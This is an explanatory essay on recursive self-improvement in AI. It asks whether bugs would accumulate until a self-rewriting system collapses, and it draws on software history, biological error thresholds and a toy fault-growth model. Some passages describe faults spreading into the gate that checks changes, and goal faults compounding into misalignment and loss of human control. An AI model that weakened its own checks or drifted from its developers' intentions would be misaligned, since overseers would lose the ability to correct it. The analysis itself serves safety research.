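# Would self-improving AI break down under its own bugs? The error-cascade argument and the safety debate over recursive self-improvement

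## What self-improving AI is, and what the bug argument claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then does the same. Each round, from the old version to the accepted new one, is a generation. For decades the process was an abstract idea about a distant future. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that it now seems plausible, because the best current systems can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently over long periods, and that AI companies are starting to pursue it. Critics object on practical grounds that software contains bugs, and that a system that keeps rewriting itself might accumulate them until it fails in ways nobody could predict.

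In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. He predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

People now routinely associate recursive self-improvement with Good's intelligence explosion, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the explosion is a stronger claim. It requires self-improvement to speed up until AI far exceeds human ability, and self-improvement could instead slow down. If the first generation gains 10 points and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 20 points. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively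 Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that makes the extra assumption explicit. He assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design the next generation.

### What makes self-improvement recursive

Recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at making improvements. Many programs that change themselves don't meet this requirement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to escape detection, and Yampolskiy classes them as self-modifying only. A program can also improve itself without getting better at making improvements. His example is an optimiser, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

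Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the difference into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

Here Xₖ is whatever is under revision at version k, Fₖ is the feedback on it, and Iₖ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-improvement, X changes from round to round while I stays the same, but in the recursive case the improver is also under revision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states the same idea as a test of whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Systems that search for better programs under fixed rules fail this test, and the survey counts them as precursors.

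A rising score is weak evidence about whether an agent has improved itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that an agent can do better when it retries a task without having improved itself. To isolate the causes of a gain, its experiments compare a fresh rewrite without feedback, a series of versions that inherit earlier work but get no feedback, and a series with both inherited work and feedback.

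The "self" also needs defining, because after many generations little of the original code may remain, and a model that trains a separate successor has not, strictly speaking, edited itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore uses the word only to describe the structure of the process, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement more strictly in *When AI builds itself*, as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that it has not reached that point.

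### What can change, and who checks it

Most current work concerns agents built on language models. Such an agent has a trained model, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers called weights. It also has a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that make the model act as an agent. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, since a better workshop lets the same hands do more. In one of its examples, the model stays the same, but the agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds to check changes it couldn't check before.

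The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to rewrite because it is readable code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, edits its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen. Other systems change the weights through the training data. A model generates worked solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. Training code is another target. *NeoHorse-1* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether agents can modify a training algorithm in ways that improve later training runs. Most broadly, AI systems take on parts of the research process, proposing hypotheses and running experiments whose results shape the next system.

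Some of these changes last longer than others. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, observe that a revised answer vanishes when the task ends, while changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. Likewise, an error in a tool that every future version uses goes on having effects, while an error in a discarded draft does not.

Human involvement also varies. Chen and colleagues sort systems into three groups. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, the system scores changes automatically while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed fall in the second group, though the leading companies' internal work is visible only through what they publish. Scribner (2026) writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that AI systems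 at OpenAI already do much of the work of training new experimental models, while people direct the experiments. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly shown the strong, recursive kind of self-improvement.

### A small example: the sorting routine

Suppose a program keeps a shop's payment records and can edit its own code. It writes a faster version of the routine that sorts payments by time. The new routine files each payment under its time stamp, in thousandths of a second, and then reads the payments back in order. This works unless two payments have the same time stamp, in which case the second overwrites the first.

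The overwriting is a *fault*, meaning a mistake in code, data, weights or goals that can make a system behave wrongly. "Bug" is the everyday word for a fault in code. Before the new routine goes into use, a test suite runs it on 1,000 lists of ten payments, checks the results and measures the time taken. The test suite is the *gate*, meaning the test, reviewer or proof checker that accepts or rejects a proposed change.

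Suppose the tests draw their time stamps at random from a million possible values. Ten payments make 45 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the whole suite contains 0.045 matches on average. About 96% of the time it contains none, so every test passes and the gate accepts the change. The shop then has a *silent fault*, one that no current test reveals. It also has a *regression*, the loss of something that worked before a change, because the old routine handled equal time stamps correctly.

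The shop wants every payment, in the right order, quickly. The gate measures tests passed and seconds saved, which together form a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for what the shop wants. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) write the real aim as a true score J, which may be impossible to compute, and the gate as a procedure V that must always stop with a yes or a no. A gate is sound if it approves a move from version p to version q only when J(q) > J(p). It is complete if it approves every move that raises J. The shop's gate is unsound, at least if a lost payment matters more than the time saved. A gate that rejected every move would be sound but would prevent any improvement.

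Some damage takes many generations to show. For example, each later version might save a little memory by cutting a few more letters from the note stored with each payment, while no test checks the notes. Every change would pass and none would do noticeable harm, but after thirty generations the notes would be gone. This is *drift*, gradual movement away from the intended behaviour over many accepted changes.

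### Testing and formal verification

A single test with two equal time stamps would have exposed the faulty routine, but someone has to think of that test. Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and gives direct evidence about those inputs only. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The specification for the sorting routine might require that, for every list of payments, the output contains exactly the same payments, with none placed ahead of an earlier one. The new routine doesn't meet that specification, so no valid proof that it does can exist, and a gate that required one would have rejected the change, however rare the bad case.

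The proof covers only what the specification requires. If the shop had required only that payments be in order of time, the faulty routine would have met the specification, and so would a routine that always returned an empty list.

In their paper, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conjectured that picking the best answer from several AI agents could beat the best single agent. When they checked their algebra in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, the check revealed a counterexample they had missed. But Lean could not check whether their assumptions fit real coding agents, the question they say matters most.

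In practice, most gates rely on something closer to testing. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) looked at 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% judge their changes against a machine-checkable target, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical objective. Where no such target exists, developers often use another language model to judge the changes. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checks guaranteed to be sound and call the rest "judges". They rank the signals from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and report that the better demonstrations of self-improvement tend to use stronger signals.

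### The bug argument, step by step

In the shop example, a later version of the program reuses the new sorting routine in its own test suite to put test results in order of time. Occasionally a failed test and a passed test finish in the same thousandth of a second. If the pass comes second, it overwrites the failure and the gate reports a clean run. The bug that affected payments now affects the gate, so changes that the old test suite would have stopped can get through.

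The bug argument holds that something like this would happen to any system that rewrites itself for long enough. Liu and colleagues list the accumulation of errors across generations among the obstacles to reliable self-improvement, and the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Roman Yampolskiy had made versions of the argument much earlier, Lanier from experience with software and Yampolskiy by analogy with biological mutation. In numbered form it runs:

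1. Every change to a system risks introducing a fault.
2. Some of these faults escape the gate.
3. Later versions build on the parts that contain them.
4. Some of the escaped faults lie in the improver or in the gate, where they cause more faults or let more through.
5. So failures escalate over the generations, until the system breaks down or behaves in ways nobody could predict.

On their own, the first two premises imply only that faults accumulate steadily. If each generation adds two silent faults and nobody removes any, there will be two hundred after a hundred generations. Building on faulty parts makes the old faults harder to remove. For example, if another routine in the shop's program were later changed to correct the day's total for missing payments, repairing the sort would make the total wrong. The fourth premise leads to escalation because, once the improver and the gate are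 faulty, the number of new faults in a generation depends on how many already exist.

People have drawn two opposite conclusions from this, depending on what they expect the faults to damage. One is that bugs would stop an intelligence explosion. Each generation needs working abilities to produce the next, so if faults wear those abilities down, the process stalls or collapses long before AI far exceeds people. Heusser (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on a software consultancy's blog, that the process cannot work. He compares it to photocopying a photocopy, which loses quality each time until little of the original is left.

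The other conclusion is that bugs would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous. A fault in a system's goals wouldn't necessarily make it worse at programming or research, so it could keep producing more capable successors whose behaviour moved further from what people intended. Anthropic says the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. It presents this as one possibility and describes another in which models discover better ways to keep their successors aligned.

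## The argument from software experience and from biology

Lanier's essay *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in 2000, contains an early version of the bug argument. Neither Lanier nor, later, Yampolskiy had a self-improving AI to examine, so both argued by analogy. An analogy can show how a failure might happen, and a counterexample from the same field can show that the failure isn't inevitable, but neither can show how often a system that works differently would fail.

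### Lanier on brittle software

Lanier was writing against forecasts that computers would soon design their own successors and overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially under Moore's Law, with computing speed at a given price doubling about every year and a half, but he denied that software was keeping up.

He called the main problem "brittleness", and wrote that software "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program from running at all, instead of just making it work less well. He also saw "a reverse Moore's Law" in which programs became slower and more bloated as processors became faster. Much of his evidence came from his own experience. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. In 2000, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

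Lanier gave several reasons for this. Doubling the amount of data often more than doubles the work. Hard disk capacity had grown faster than connection speeds, which created bottlenecks. Large programs also contain legacy code that newer parts have to fit around, and programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities. Programmers in a hurry rarely make their code easy to maintain, and he thought non-human programmers might behave the same way.

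Lanier's central question was whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because software is inherently so. A machine that programs better than people could escape the problem in the first case but would inherit it in the second. Lanier wrote that if the forecasts had any credibility, this was the most important question about humanity's future. He claimed only "metaphorical support" for the view that the difficulty is intrinsic. If species are like programs, he reasoned, then nature has a software crisis too, because evolution has no fast way to make large changes. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

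He concluded that bad software protects people, calling its flaws "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots, which would be left begging people to reboot them. But this conclusion depends on the robots being unable to reboot each other, as well as on their software being brittle.

### Kurzweil on dependable software

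The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Lanier had attacked, replied in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge in 2001. He denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing the software that lands aircraft and the software that monitors patients in critical care. He said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. As for slow programs, he invited Lanier to try real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought programs respond slowly because users keep demanding new functions, and that if users stopped, faster hardware would soon remove the delays.

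Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", meaning that people absorbed in today's difficulties underestimate how far their field will advance. He recalled biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. Scientists announced a working draft in 2000.

The aircraft example shows that complex software can be reliable. But Lanier had written that it was essentially impossible to make computers do complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way", and Kurzweil's examples show only reliability. Engineers make landing software dependable by deciding precisely what it must do, testing it at length and changing it cautiously. A self-improving system would change itself constantly, and might change the parts that check it for errors.

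Careful engineering does not remove faults in the specification either. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, the flight-control software worked as its designers had specified, but it acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### Lehman's laws of software evolution

Meir Lehman and László Bélády made a more systematic study of problems like those Lanier complained about in legacy code, using successive releases of IBM's operating system OS/360. Fred Brooks, who had managed the system's development, described their findings in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The number of modules (separate pieces of the program) grew by a steady amount with each release, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Repairs tended to damage the program's structure, so later repairs had to affect more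 of the program.

Lehman later formulated several laws of software evolution, two of which bear on the bug argument. Under the law of continuing change, a program in real-world use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Under the law of increasing complexity, each round of changes makes the program more complex unless someone works to maintain or reduce its complexity. Lehman applied these laws to programs that are part of human activity and exempted those that a specification defines completely. In the shop example, a programmer can finish the sorting routine, but the record-keeping system as a whole will need changes for as long as the shop does business.

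The laws support the premise that later versions build on faulty parts and make them harder to repair. They don't predict collapse, because under the law of increasing complexity a system grows more complex "unless" someone does the work of simplifying it. IBM has done enough of that work to keep z/OS, a descendant of OS/360, in use today. Growth doesn't always slow down either. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that they had expected the core of the Linux operating system to grow more slowly as it became more complex, but its growth had been accelerating for several years.

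Much therefore depends on whether a self-improving AI spends effort simplifying its own code. It has no reason to do this if the gate for accepting changes measures only speed and tests passed.

### Yampolskiy on bugs as mutations

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) challenged researchers to build safety mechanisms that still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. He explained that some people think this is impossible because design errors increase with a system's complexity, proportionally or perhaps exponentially, and a single bug in a self-improving system "will violate all safety guarantees". Defective hardware could also introduce a "random mutation" after the design is complete.

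The claim about a single bug is too strong, since a spelling mistake in an error message needn't affect any guarantee. But it does hold for a bug in a critical place, such as the gate. The hardware mutation is the closest parallel to biology and the easiest to prevent. A computer can calculate a short numerical fingerprint of its code, compare it with a stored one, and restore a clean copy if the two differ.

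Yampolskiy made the gradual version of the argument in 2015. He wrote that bugs that don't harm a system's performance are very hard to detect, so they may accumulate over generations and build on each other until they reach a critical mass. The system might then malfunction, misjudge the quality of its successors, or break down completely. He called this conceptually similar to the accumulation of mutations in evolution. He didn't estimate how fast the bugs would accumulate. The passage is one item in a long list of possible obstacles, which also includes physical limits on computing and theorems by Rice and Löb on what programs and proofs can establish.

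Yampolskiy's two papers each contain one of the two conclusions that people draw from the bug argument. In 2013 he feared that a safe machine would design an unsafe upgrade and so become "more capable and more dangerous". In 2015 he presented accumulating bugs as a reason self-improvement might not work.

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) added that the number of possible internal states of a program grows exponentially with the number of its variables. Turchin inferred that a more complex AI will need exponentially more testing for hidden failures, or it will accumulate more bugs at each stage. But testers don't have to try every combination, because engineers divide programs into parts that they can test separately. People use programs with 300 on-off settings every day, even though those settings have more combinations than the observable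 universe has atoms. Turchin's inference holds best for systems whose parts affect one another so much that engineers can't test them separately.

### What would replace natural selection

Life has survived more than three billion years of imperfect DNA copying. Organisms with seriously harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection removes many of those mutations. Whether it removes them as fast as they arise depends on rates that biologists study with mathematical models. In a self-improving AI, the gate would have to remove harmful changes, as natural selection does in living things.

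Natural selection tests whole organisms in the conditions where they live, whereas a test suite covers only what somebody thought of. But natural selection doesn't preserve abilities that an organism doesn't currently need. The distant ancestors of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably without harm because their food contained plenty. The loss was the biological equivalent of a silent fault, and tens of millions of years later sailors on long voyages died of scurvy because of it.

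*Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) measured how often programs still pass their own test suites after a random change. Across three simple kinds of change, the programs passed 37% of the time. This counts against Lanier's view that software breaks before it bends. It is less reassuring about silent faults, because a harmful change can also pass if the tests don't cover the behavior it affects.

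Gates also have trouble detecting small declines in performance. Turchin reports that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games against the old version. Suppose a gate accepts any new version that wins at least half of 10,000 games, with no draws. A slightly worse version, which wins 49.5% of games on average, would still pass about 16% of the time. If the gate used only 100 games, that version would pass about half the time. A long series of such declines would be drift, even if the gate measures the right thing and reports its results accurately.

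Software does have some advantages over living things. Engineers can keep an exact copy of every earlier version and go back to it, which a species can't do, and they can keep some parts fixed. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system's goals and verification module would have to stay unchanged, like the stretches of DNA that many species share almost unaltered. In the bug argument, failures escalate because faults spread into the verification module. Keeping that module fixed would prevent this, but tests written for an early version might not be able to judge what later versions can do.

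The mutations also differ. Biological mutations are random with respect to what the organism needs, and people have had little success writing large programs by random change and selection. As an April Fools' joke in 2016, Yampolskiy announced on social media that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) grew out of that joke and identifies computing resources as the main limitation on evolving software.

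A language model edits code deliberately, so far fewer of its changes are useless or damaging than if they were random mutations. But a plausible mistake is probably more likely to pass review than a random one, and a model may repeat the same mistake wherever the same problem occurs.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann considered whether machines that build machines must get worse. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann describes a critical size below which the process is "degenerative" and above which it can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself.

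Von Neumann described a machine that could build a copy of itself or something more complicated. Degeneration seems natural in ordinary manufacturing because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. His machine is a general-purpose constructor that builds whatever the instructions on a tape describe, then copies the tape and puts the copy into the new machine. The complexity of the product depends on the tape, so with a longer tape the constructor can build something more complicated than itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that living cells reproduce themselves although no engineered manufacturing system could, so engineers' failure to build something doesn't prove it impossible.

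Von Neumann's design also undermines Heusser's comparison with photocopying a photocopy, because a computer can copy digital instructions exactly. But exact copying also preserves faults, and von Neumann's design doesn't explain where a better one would come from.

Von Neumann's threshold concerns complexity rather than bugs, and the two don't always go together. Hall discusses AM and Eurisko, programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that seemed at first to learn in an open-ended way but then stopped making progress. Critics of unlimited self-improvement called the idea "the bootstrap fallacy" because of such failures. Hall attributes the ceiling to the difficulty of searching through ever more possibilities, so these programs are evidence that self-improvement can stall, but not that bugs make it stall. Nobody has measured where the threshold would lie for modern AI systems, or shown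 that they have a single threshold.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a different obstacle in a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They wrote that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake and expected it to slow the study of human intelligence.

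According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted for the singularity.

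Kurzweil's main answer to Allen, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), was that the brain's design is simpler than the brain, which he had already argued in *One Half an Argument*. He estimated that the genome, without its repetitions, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. A full description of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. He concluded that the genome must contain instructions for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram, and he expected scientists to work out the principles. But a short description can still be hard to understand, since a few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them.

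AI developers have since avoided much of this dispute by training large networks on data to produce language models, without a detailed understanding of the brain or of the networks themselves. The complexity brake therefore turned out to be a weak limit on building capable AI. It may limit the checking of AI more, because people who don't understand how a model works can't inspect it for faults the way they inspect ordinary code.

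The brake also differs from the bug argument in that it predicts each improvement will take more effort than the last, whereas the bug argument predicts that improvements will introduce faults that later versions inherit. A process could slow down without any faults, or speed up while faults accumulate.

### Are human teams a fair comparison?

People introduce bugs every day into programs of millions of lines, and many of those programs have kept working and improving for decades. Similarly, Hall points out that every scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but he sees no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn in the long run. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community. These examples are good evidence that imperfect improvers can keep improving something without wrecking it.

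Experience with ordinary software is weaker evidence about a system that improves itself. A bug in a word processor doesn't damage the judgement of the programmer who has to fix it, but in recursive self-improvement the faulty program may be the one that writes or tests the next version.

Human teams also contain people with different training, who make different mistakes, and users outside the team report failures that nobody inside it noticed. Von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine built from unreliable parts can work reliably if it duplicates them and takes majority votes, provided the parts fail rarely enough and independently. A thousand copies of one model don't fail independently, because they can all miss the same fault. Turchin expects different AIs to fail in different ways, which could help them find each other's errors.

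AI could also maintain software better than people do. It doesn't get tired, and it could do the tedious restructuring that Lanier's hurried programmers put off. That would remove some of the human causes of bad software, but the time pressure would remain if the companies running the AI were racing each other.

### Lanier's prediction in 2026

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive, which he pictured as "a planet of helpdesks". He also wrote that, judging by the previous half century of software, computers would not become "virtuoso engineers".

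AI now writes much of the software that people use to build AI. According to the security company Fluid Attacks, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

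Lanier was therefore wrong to think that the poor record of software would keep computers from doing serious engineering. His question about the nature of software remains open, because we can't tell from the amount of code an AI writes how many faults the code contains or how they will affect later versions. His idea of bad software as insurance has held up less well, because it depended on machines needing people to repair them. An AI that can find and fix bugs needs people less, even if the software it works on is as brittle as ever.

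## When faults pile up and when they die out

A system that rewrites itself can remove faults as well as add them, so the bug argument depends on which happens faster. A small model illustrates this with invented numbers that don't describe any real system.

### A model of fault growth

Let B be the number of silent faults in the current version. During the next generation, new tests and everyday use expose some of them, and repairs remove a share r. The old faults also cause new ones, on average g for each old fault, perhaps because a later routine relies on the faulty behaviour or because the fault weakens the gate. Ordinary changes add a further number of faults, a, that have nothing to do with the old ones. So

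next B = (1 − r + g)B + a

Suppose a = 10, r = 0.3 and g = 0.1, and the first version has no faults. After one generation there are 10 faults. The next generation keeps a net 80% of those and adds 10 more, for a total of 18. Removals increase with the number of faults while a stays the same, so growth slows and the total settles at a/(r − g), which is 50. If g is 0.35 instead, each old fault leads to an average of 1.05 faults in the next generation, and the total exceeds 2,000 after 50 generations.

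| Generations | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 | g = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 126 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 331 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 2,093 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 26,100 |

In all three columns, changes introduce faults, some faults escape the gate, and old faults cause new ones. The first four premises of the bug argument can therefore be true while its conclusion is false. A cascade requires g to exceed r, which the existence of bugs doesn't imply. When g and r are equal, faults grow steadily but don't escalate.

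The number of new faults per generation, a, doesn't affect which side of the threshold a system is on. With g at 0.35, cutting new faults from ten per generation to one only delays the 2,000th fault from generation 50 to generation 95. But a stable number of faults isn't necessarily safe, since one of the fifty could be in the system's goals.

Turchin notes that people often compare recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron. The same arithmetic applies to faults, with 1 − r + g as the multiplier.

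The model treats r as constant, but faults in the gate would lower it. Suppose every 100 silent faults reduce r by five percentage points, with g at 0.1 and a at 10. The number of faults then settles at about 59. But if one bad generation pushed the total above about 341, removals could no longer keep up and faults would grow without limit. This threshold is one way to interpret the "critical mass" of errors that Yampolskiy described when he compared bugs to mutations.

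### The same equation in the biology of ageing

In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that cells age through a similar feedback. Cells make proteins with machinery that itself contains proteins, so a mistake in the machinery leads to more mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give Orgel's equation as

next error rate = E + α × current error rate

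Here E is the baseline error rate and α measures how strongly errors in the machinery carry over into new proteins. The error rate grows without limit if α is 1 or more. Orgel first presented the decline as inevitable, but in 1970 he published a correction that allowed for a stable error rate when α is below 1.

The evidence for the ageing theory is weak. Many experiments found no more faulty proteins in old cells than in young ones, though their methods may have missed small differences. Zheng and colleagues replaced one yeast gene with another strain's version, which reduced errors by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%. This result supports a link between errors and lifespan, but it doesn't show that errors escalate as a cell ages.

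### When a single fault is fatal

Some faults could end the process at once, for example by destroying the system's ability to edit code. To continue, the process must avoid every such fault. If each change has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal fault, the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A check that blocks 95% of fatal faults cuts the risk per change to 0.005% and raises the chance of survival to about 95%.

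However, the same gate gives only a 61% chance of surviving 10,000 changes and less than a 1% chance of surviving 100,000. A system that makes ten times as many changes must cut the risk per change to a tenth to keep the same chance of survival. At one change a day, 1,000 changes take almost three years, but at 100 a day they take ten days.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen asked in 1971 how much information the first self-copying molecules could have preserved. Suppose the best molecule is a sequence of N positions, and copying gets each position wrong with probability μ. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − μ)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−μN) when μ is small. If the best sequence makes W₀ copies for every copy that a rival makes, it survives only if W₀ × e^(−μN) is greater than 1. The critical error rate is therefore

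μ_c = ln(W₀)/N

*Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* calls this combination of error rate, length and advantage the central result of the theory. For a tenfold advantage, ln(W₀) is about 2.3, so the best sequence can persist with an average of at most 2.3 errors per copy. At a 1% error rate, that allows about 230 positions. Doubling the length at the same error rate would require a hundredfold advantage.

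When the mutation rate is above the error threshold, the population loses the best sequence even though that sequence still reproduces fastest. HIV may live near its threshold, according to *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*. Some researchers hope to defeat viruses with drugs that push their mutation rates over the threshold.

The threshold rises if some errors are harmless. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, simulated about 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 positions long, whose best form had a tenfold advantage. About 40% of single changes left the molecule's shape intact. Their formula predicted a threshold of 5% errors per position, and the threshold in the simulation was between 4.5% and 4.8%. Without harmless changes, the formula gives about 3%.

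Whether there is a sharp threshold also depends on how errors affect fitness. Eigen's formula assumes one excellent sequence and many equally poor ones. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives an example with no sharp threshold, in which each error has a small effect and the effects add up. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes a case where fitness declines gradually as the mutation rate rises. A self-improving AI might also decline gradually if most of its faults each did a little harm.

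*Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) applies Eigen's idea to evolving programs. Eigen's molecules risk an error at every position each time they reproduce, but in ordinary software, a computer copies unchanged lines of code exactly. If an AI edits 100 lines of a million-line program, only those 100 lines can contain new mistakes, although they may interact badly with the rest. Retraining a model is closer to Eigen's case because it can alter every weight at once.

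Eigen's threshold also creates a paradox. A molecule needs more accurate copying machinery to preserve more information, but it has to be longer to encode that machinery. A self-improving AI has a similar problem, since a better gate usually requires more code, which can contain its own faults. The AI's problem is milder because people can write and check the first gate, while the first molecules had no such help.

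### Muller's ratchet

Eigen's formula assumes a very large population. In a small one, the best version can disappear by bad luck even when the error rate is below the threshold. The geneticist Hermann Muller described how such losses accumulate in organisms that reproduce without sex. Offspring inherit all of their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes add new ones. Once the last individual without a harmful mutation dies childless, the best remaining individuals have at least one, and later the best have at least two. Reverse mutations are rare, so the process resembles a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

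In 1978 John Haigh derived a formula for the average number of individuals with no harmful mutations. In a population of size P, with U new harmful mutations per birth and each one reducing reproduction by a fraction s, the number is P × e^(−U/s). In a population of 10,000 with one new harmful mutation in every ten births, about 67 individuals have none if each mutation reduces reproduction by 2%. If each reduces it by only 1%, the formula gives fewer than one, so the ratchet turns quickly because selection removes mild mutations too slowly to preserve the mutation-free group. The equivalent in software would be small faults that a gate can barely distinguish from chance variation.

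Biologists have observed the ratchet in laboratory populations of viruses and bacteria. Sex counteracts it, because a child can inherit an undamaged stretch of DNA from each parent. Programmers can do something similar by combining working modules from different versions, provided the modules are compatible, but an AI that keeps only its latest version can't do this.

### Restoring earlier versions

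Saving a copy of every version should stop the ratchet, as long as someone notices that something is wrong and restores a clean ancestor. In the shop from the earlier example, every copy saved in the last year might contain the faulty sorting routine. The archive would still contain the older, correct routine, but nobody would have a reason to restore it if the fault had gone unnoticed.

A programmer can easily find the version that introduced a fault, but only with a test that reveals it. The programmer tests the middle version, discards the half of the history that can't contain the change, and repeats. If the fault stayed in place after it first appeared, ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 versions.

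*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a paper on using language models to repair regressions, warns that reversing an entire faulty change can also undo the improvements it contained. It is better to find the change that caused the regression and repair only the faulty part. In the shop, restoring the old routine would prevent further losses but wouldn't bring back the payments that the new one had already overwritten.

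In the fault-growth model, restoring an earlier version resets B but doesn't change r or g. With g at 0.35, going back from generation 40 to generation 10 cuts the total from about 1,200 faults to 126. If nothing else changes, the total returns to 1,200 after 30 more generations. The benefit lasts only if something is carried back to the older version, such as a test for the fault that caused the trouble.

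### What changes when AI writes the code

Firefox provides a baseline from a large project with human reviewers. In *RippleGUItester*, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found that 11,910 of the 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025 (12.2%) had introduced new bugs. That is nearly six faulty changes a day, and they call it a conservative estimate. Firefox has remained usable, so this many faults need not cause a collapse when people keep repairing them. However, the figure combines a and g, because some faults came from new features and others from attempts to repair old faults. For example, a repair to the address of the Passwords page made the page open in a pop-up window in some cases.

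AI can make many more changes per day, which is a problem if faults are found at a fixed rate over time. Suppose users report 30% of the silent faults each month. With one generation a month, r is 0.3. With thirty equally large generations a month, r drops to about 0.012 per generation because users have only a day to find faults in each one. If g stays at 0.1, the number of faults now grows in a process that was stable, even though the programmers and users are as good as before. Automated tests avoid this problem if they run in every generation, but they find only the kinds of fault that they cover.

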